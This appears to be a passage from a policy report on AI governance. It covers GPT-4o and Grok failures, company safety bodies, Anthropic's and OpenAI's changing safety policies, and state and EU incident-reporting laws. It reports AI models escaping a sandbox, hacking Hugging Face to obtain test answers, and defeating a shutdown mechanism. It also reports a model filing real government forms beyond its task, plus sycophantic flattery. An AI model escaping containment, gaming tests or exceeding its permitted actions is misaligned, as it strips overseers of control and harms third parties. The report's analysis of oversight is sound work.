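Even reviewed changes can have large effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts that xAI had used at different times. Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but took a position when given the July 6 prompt. If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, the change in prompt alone caused the difference.

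### How the failures compare

| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Further training | System prompt | Software that added old instructions |
| Review before release | Automated tests, expert testers and a user trial | Someone bypassed it | xAI described its usual tests but not whether it ran them on this update |
| What went wrong | OpenAI overrode testers' doubts | One person could change the prompt alone | Nobody caught the added instructions |
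| How it came to light | Users complained while OpenAI monitored feedback | Users posted the strange replies | Users and xAI's staff noticed |

OpenAI's reviewers warned the company, but it did not act on their warning. Another test might have helped by measuring what had been only an impression, but the testers also needed the power to stop the release. In May, one person could bypass xAI's review, so the remedy was a technical lock on the prompt. In July, xAI needed to test all the instructions that reached the model, whatever their source.

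Both companies reversed their changes within days, far faster than FDA could remove Makena, because a developer can replace a model on its own servers without anyone's permission. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many of them to the fault.

### When a change needs a new assessment

EU rules treat whether a changed model is legally new separately from whether it needs a new risk assessment. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's later work on its own model never makes it a new model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

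The Commission expects few modifications to reach that threshold. Yet Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that companies have materially changed a model's capabilities with a small amount of data and far less than a third of the computing power. The edit to Grok's prompt in May needed almost none. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change.

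The second question falls under the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that this would mean 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the text. Before release, a developer must explain in a report why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The examples include:

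- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- a material change in how people use it or what products it is part of;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The Code requires this report to include the system prompt.

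The Code sensibly sets no number for "materially", because no single measure would suit both a new tool and a rewritten prompt. But the developer has to judge how large a change is before fully assessing it. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle". If the Code had been in force, OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that the update needed no new assessment, and discovered its mistake only after release. A predetermined change control plan, like those the FDA authorises for medical devices, reduces this problem by fixing the permitted changes and their tests in advance.

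xAI's own policy leaves more to the company's discretion. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between those assessments it "may" run smaller tests, for instance after releasing an updated model or after a serious incident. The framework lists system prompts among the company's safeguards, but does not name a change of prompt as a reason to test again. Such a change would count only if xAI believed that it had materially altered the risk. The framework also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a repeat of Grok's racist posts might not lead to a new assessment at all.

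### Small changes that add up

A threshold for single changes can miss a large change that arrives in small steps. Suppose a model flatters users in 10 percent of its answers, and its developer reassesses it only if an update raises that rate by at least a tenth. Five updates then each raise the rate by 8 percent of its previous level:

10 → 10.8 → 11.7 → 12.6 → 13.6 → 14.7 percent

No single update reaches the threshold, but the model now flatters users almost 50% more often than the original did. If the developer had compared each version with the original, the second update would have crossed it.

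Small changes are also harder to detect. The developer would need to test about 23,000 answers from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 10.8 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. It would need fewer than 800 from each version to have the same chance of detecting the whole rise from 10 to 14.7 percent. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could therefore test honestly every time and never detect the increase.

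The Code offers some protection against this. In a full assessment, the developer judges whether the model's total risk is acceptable under criteria it has already written down, not just how much risk the latest update added. The six-month reports also limit how long changes can build up unexamined. However, a developer may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment it still considers appropriate, so it could keep relying on an old test result through a long series of updates that each seemed too small to affect that result.

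Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the original version and its test results, and running the same tests on every later version with its current prompt, tools and filters. xAI's simulations of the posts that triggered Grok's misbehavior in July could be one of these tests. Developers would still have to add tests as people found new uses for the model. OpenAI said people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less often a year before the April update, so even a thorough set of tests from GPT-4o's launch might have left out the conversations in which flattery did the most harm.

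## Safety committees and written commitments at AI companies

OpenAI's testers could not block the flattering GPT-4o update. But AI companies have set up bodies with a formal say over safety, and have written policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Several of the best-known bodies closed within two years. The policies have lasted longer, partly because the companies can rewrite them.

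### Seven bodies and what became of them

| Body | Dates | Mandate | Power over releases | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council | March to April 2019 | Advise on the ethics of AI | None | Google ended it after nine days |
| Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Active by 2023 | Approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models | Approval required | Microsoft ran one test without approval; little public record since |
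| Superalignment, OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research how to control AI smarter than people | None | OpenAI dissolved it |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Until October 2024 | Advise on preparing for AI that matches people at most work | None | OpenAI disbanded it |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | September 2024 to February 2026 | Explain and promote the company's mission | None | OpenAI disbanded it |
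| Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Since May 2024 | Oversee safety decisions | Can halt a release | Active |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic | Since 2023 | Choose directors and advise on safety policy | Mostly indirect, through the board | Active |

None of the four bodies that closed could hold back a product, so closing them did not remove a required approval. Google's council had eight outside members and was due to meet four times in 2019. After more than 2,000 employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, Google ended the council. It said the council could not work as intended in that climate and that the company would seek outside views in other ways. The council closed too early to be good evidence about whether review fades.

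OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its head, Miles Brundage, left to do independent research. OpenAI called the end of its Mission Alignment team a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist.

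OpenAI's explanations may be true, because a company can do safety research without a team named for it. But a named team has a leader who can complain when the company withholds what it promised, as Leike did. Once the team's members move to other groups, outsiders can no longer tell whether the work continues.

The Deployment Safety Board had more formal power, but in late 2022, months before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after the article appeared. The board relied on Microsoft and OpenAI to bring decisions to it, just as xAI's review of prompt changes relied on employees to submit them.

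### A committee that has used its power

OpenAI's leadership usually makes the first decision about safeguards, and the company's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which leadership approves or rejects. Sam Altman sat on the committee at first but left in September 2024, when it became independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

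Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review. His testimony is rare evidence that an internal body has used its power over releases. In the quoted passage, Kolter did not name the models or explain what OpenAI changed during the delays, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee found serious problems.

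OpenAI would also find this committee hard to abolish, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its role a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025. Anthropic's Trust is also part of its company's legal structure. Its members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose some of the directors. Both bodies with a firm legal footing have survived, while OpenAI's management could close the three research and advisory teams by reassigning staff. But seven bodies are a small sample, and some are well known only because they ended badly.

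### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of AI capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This worked a little like an expiry rule, since the company had to stop profitable work if its safety work was late.

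Anthropic could change the rule, however, and did so in its early revisions. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists where the company had fallen short by October 2024. Anthropic had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months.

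The company said a three-month interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial. But a researcher who misses an IRB's renewal date has to stop work and cannot double the approval period.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic made a second revision, narrowing its next security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of users from getting help with weapons. The argument is reasonable, but the company eased the requirement just before it had to meet it.

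One of the policy's most important thresholds concerned AI that could do much of the work of AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

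Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the company's commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. In the current version (2026), Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. It reasons that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

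The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for the change for about a year and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

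The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This criticism has force, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back and rivals are close. Anthropic feared having to pause while careless rivals went on, but it acknowledged in the new policy that this had not yet happened when it gave up the promise.

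Anthropic's strongest reply is that a promise it would break under pressure gives false comfort, and that announcing its real intentions is more honest. But its argument about competition could excuse almost any future weakening of its commitments, because a frontier developer can nearly always point to a rival that might continue development.

Anthropic made the change openly and gave a reason, as federal agencies did when they ended yearly IRB review for low-risk studies. Unlike the agencies, which relaxed a rule for researchers, Anthropic relaxed one for itself.

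Critics returned to the subject when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. On November 18, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco that Hendrycks directs, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three specific charges from the Center:

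- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage;
- it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause;
- it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. The second charge is accurate, although "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy with an explanation and a log of changes. It is harder to establish whether the share sale influenced the February revision. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, so commercial rivalry clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that the company weakened its policy to please investors.

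### What replaced it

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. These concern "highly capable" models, roughly ones that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all rivals with such models have strong protections, it will match those protections, and delay until it does. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it would often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition applied.

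Two new practices do not depend on rivals. One is a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists Anthropic's safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and grades its own progress against them. It may change them, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot reach it. It has met some of the goals so far. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months ahead of its target date.

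The other is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the catastrophic risks from all its publicly deployed models and from some that only its staff use, describe its safeguards and any changes to them since the last report, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. Because the reports are due on a schedule, even a model released long ago is reviewed again. The FDA's yearly reviews of old follow-up studies had the same advantage.

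Staff experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it and send it to the board and the Trust. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. This is a useful safeguard because the company's new approach makes it easier to use that argument as an excuse.

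Outside review is optional in most cases. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand a review in other cases and to approve or reject the reviewer. Anthropic still proposes the reviewer, whereas in the Gujarat experiment the economists assigned auditors at random.

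### Whether the reports came on time

Anthropic has met the only Risk Report deadline that has come due so far. The first report appeared in February 2026, under the policy that took effect on February 24. The second, which runs to 186 pages, came out on August 14, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. That was on time, but near the end of the six months allowed. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

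Anthropic had made this deadline easier to meet on July 8, five weeks before the second report, by changing the policy so that a report could describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report covered models as of July 15, exactly 30 days earlier. Anthropic said the change would let it produce more thorough reports without adding recent developments at short notice, and the reports may well be better as a result. But AI can advance considerably in a month, and the policy partly compensates by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

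In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, or safety filters, that it had not noticed earlier. The gap occurred despite Anthropic's unusually detailed safety policy, and became public through a scheduled report. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

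### What the outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, reviewed parts of both reports. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic then planned changes, and in May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating from very low to low. METR's criticism may have contributed, although more capable models would have been a reason to raise the rating anyway.

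METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. For the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the reviewers also saw extensive private data. They agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

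In a related assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that a knowledgeable outsider disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, but they cannot fully check who was right.

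### A pause without a promise

Anthropic paused in 2026, after giving up its commitment to do so. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard those models required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay would last six weeks and might continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it improved monitoring, and said it would try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors.

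Amodei called these delays costly, and Anthropic announced them 11 days after its shares went on sale, when the new shareholders might have preferred a launch. This is evidence against the simplest claim about commercial pressure, that companies hold back products only when a rule forces them to. The delays may also have helped Anthropic's reputation, which critics had just attacked, and Amodei hoped they would encourage rivals to do likewise.

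A voluntary pause has a weakness the old promise did not. Anthropic decides when to start the pause, what standard its safeguards must meet and when they have met it. If it releases the model in January with the work half done, it will have broken no rule, and outsiders will struggle to tell that anything went wrong.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that employees had been trying an unreleased model trained to work on long tasks. This internal use, in effect a small trial in real conditions, revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests based on those failures.

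A more serious pause followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the Preparedness Framework. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

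OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains models with reward signals, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that time, as were many other jobs that did not yet meet new security rules. The company also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Staff are now expected to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

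The written framework may have helped here. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, so evidence that Astra might have reached it gave staff a formal reason to slow down. But OpenAI had already begun restricting its research systems immediately after the Hugging Face incident. The incident and the evidence about Astra came so close together that we cannot tell how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone.

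The new protections soon failed. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and escaped a restricted training environment, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The mechanism for shutting down the model also failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

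During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI wrote that some documentation of this kind should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an aspiration because AI models develop unexpected abilities.

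OpenAI went further on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires safety cases and a review each time a model moves to a new stage, from research to staff use and then to public release. Frontier models are trained without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which directly addresses one of September's failures.

These pauses fit the cycle of learning and forgetting that Haunschild and colleagues described. OpenAI made expensive changes right after visible failures, so commercial pressure did not prevent a response, though it could still weaken the response later. A better test will come after a year without an escape, when the monitoring still costs as much and someone proposes to cut it.

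### What applies after release

Most of what OpenAI added in 2026 applies before a model's public release. This moves approval earlier, which is sensible when a model can do damage from inside the company, but it does less for a model already in use. The November document also covers protection against misuse and misalignment after release, as well as incident response and disclosure. These measures could reveal new problems, but they depend on OpenAI noticing that something has gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports recur whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

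OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with Californian and European law. Its assessments apply to covered models already released, and in some cases to those that only OpenAI's staff use. Legal duties may therefore do more than the November document to keep released models under review.

A safety case could also help sustain review after release. Suppose OpenAI releases a model because its filters block nearly all requests for help with hacking. The safety case could specify a failure rate above which that argument no longer holds, and staff could measure the rate every month. If it rose above the limit, OpenAI would have to restrict the model or make a new case. Without such a condition, the safety case only records why the company once thought the model was safe.

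### Who can change the rules

Both companies can rewrite the policies that bind them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust cannot veto these changes, although it chooses some of the directors who vote on them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said the framework needed to change again. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

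A company can revise its safety policy often without letting review lapse. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as giving the Trust the power to demand an outside review. No one writing a policy in 2023 could have anticipated everything that models would do by 2026, and a company that followed such a policy exactly might waste effort on the wrong tests.

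Changes deserve suspicion when they relax a duty just before it applies or just after the company has missed it. Anthropic's longer testing interval and narrower security standard both fit that description, though the company gave a plausible reason for each.

A waiting period would reduce the problem. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. Any change that weakened a safeguard could instead take effect only after six months, with the old rule applying to every model released in the meantime. Anthropic could still correct its mistakes, but it would have had to either meet the stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay the model.

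## Laws that require AI incident reports and audits

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents to a government body. Developers cannot change these requirements themselves, as they can their own safety policies. California's law has applied since January 2026, but it defines an incident so narrowly that, according to state officials, OpenAI did not have to report it when its models broke into Hugging Face that July.

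### What developers must report

California's law is Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives its full text. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its answers), and a death or injury results;
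- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

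The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define the same four types of incident. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois provisions described here come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signing, so the final act may differ in some details.

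The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

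| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Death or other serious harm, and under the Code a serious cybersecurity breach |
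| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2029 | No duty to publish incident reports |

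The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Suppose a developer's staff see a suspicious alert on March 1, have good reason by March 3 to believe an incident has occurred, and confirm it on March 20. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due by March 6. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20, which would give it until April 4. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies may still miss these deadlines, as makers of medical devices often missed a 30-day reporting limit.

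In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue over an unreported incident, and only a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million can be fined. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under these laws. Even for a large developer, the fines are low. A million dollars is less than a millionth of what investors thought Anthropic was worth in November 2026, though a public lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is a more serious threat, since a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could have to pay $300 million.

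Some duties recur whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York's version is stricter because the state must agree to any other schedule.

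These rules give company policies some legal force, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. The developer can still weaken the framework first without anyone's permission, though it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which should protect oversight from the budget problem that has slowed the FDA's surveillance of devices. Both states bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. This is an expiry rule, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so a company can renew it without anyone reviewing the safety of its models.

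### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the state laws to the Hugging Face case. Both work at the Institute for Law and AI, a research group. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

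To test how well the models could hack, OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

The case clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four categories. Tampering with weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was, even though the models had escaped their sandbox. The damage was also far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized.

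The fourth category requires no injury, but it has several conditions that must all hold. Arnold and Llerena take them in turn:

- The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did.
- The break-in probably happened outside a test "designed to elicit" such behaviour. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
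- The incident had to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because limited financial harm is a long way from mass injury.

The case that the incident met the last condition is stronger than they allow. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, including an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and OpenAI later slowed its training partly because of this incident. The doubt about deception is harder to resolve. In any event, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and a cyberattack by a model fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

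Because three categories require actual harm, some alarming events fall outside the law. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident, and OpenAI would have to report it only once somebody was hurt. The part of SB 53 that protects employees uses a wider definition, which also includes thefts of weights that lead to property damage.

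Neither the flattering GPT-4o update nor Grok's praise of Hitler would have counted, even if the law had been in force and covered those models. The EU's rules might have applied to GPT-4o, because serious harm to health under the Code includes harm to mental health.

Under a strict threshold, the government also learns little that it does not already know. Officials would hear about an accident that killed more than 50 people even if the developer did not report it, but they are much less likely to hear about a narrow escape. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the requirement is circular, because officials need details to judge whether a model was deceptive or the risk had grown, but a company has to report only if the answer is already yes. They propose requiring companies to report theft of a model or loss of control even when no harm results, along with unexpected events that reveal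 dangerous abilities or failed safeguards.

A second case suggests that such events may be common. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Anthropic told the government about this itself and made it public in October. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and a model that is only trying to finish its task is hard to call deceptive.

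The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for this, and three federal agencies published voluntary recommendations for handling incidents. A federal process could eventually replace part of the state processes. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least equivalent, even if that standard does not require companies to report to California. New York would still receive copies of the reports.

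### What happens to a report

A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report on the Hugging Face attack would have left out, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI noticed the attack, how long that took and whether there had been earlier warnings. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws also don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep.

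Under the Code of Practice, a company must also describe the chain of events in its first report, update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The company investigates itself, and according to GovAI, the EU does not require an independent outside investigation.

There appears to be no public count of the reports California has received and no publicly known penalty under SB 53. Companies may still have filed reports, and the state may still have acted. Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through a portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must send its first summary to the legislature and the governor by January 1, 2027, and State of California's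 *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no earlier summary.

That summary may give readers little information. It will be anonymous and combine all the incidents the office has reviewed, and there are so few frontier developers that even a short description could identify one. If the total is zero, readers will not know whether nothing dangerous happened or dangerous events fell below the threshold.

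So far, people have learned about AI incidents in other ways, including independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, according to GovAI. The drafters of California's SB 53 meant it to produce evidence for later laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer. The report concludes that the state still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

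California may soon broaden its incident reporting requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher AI bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The recommendations appeared in November. They include broader incident reporting and power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These are proposals, and SB 53's four categories still apply.

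### Why pilots report their own mistakes

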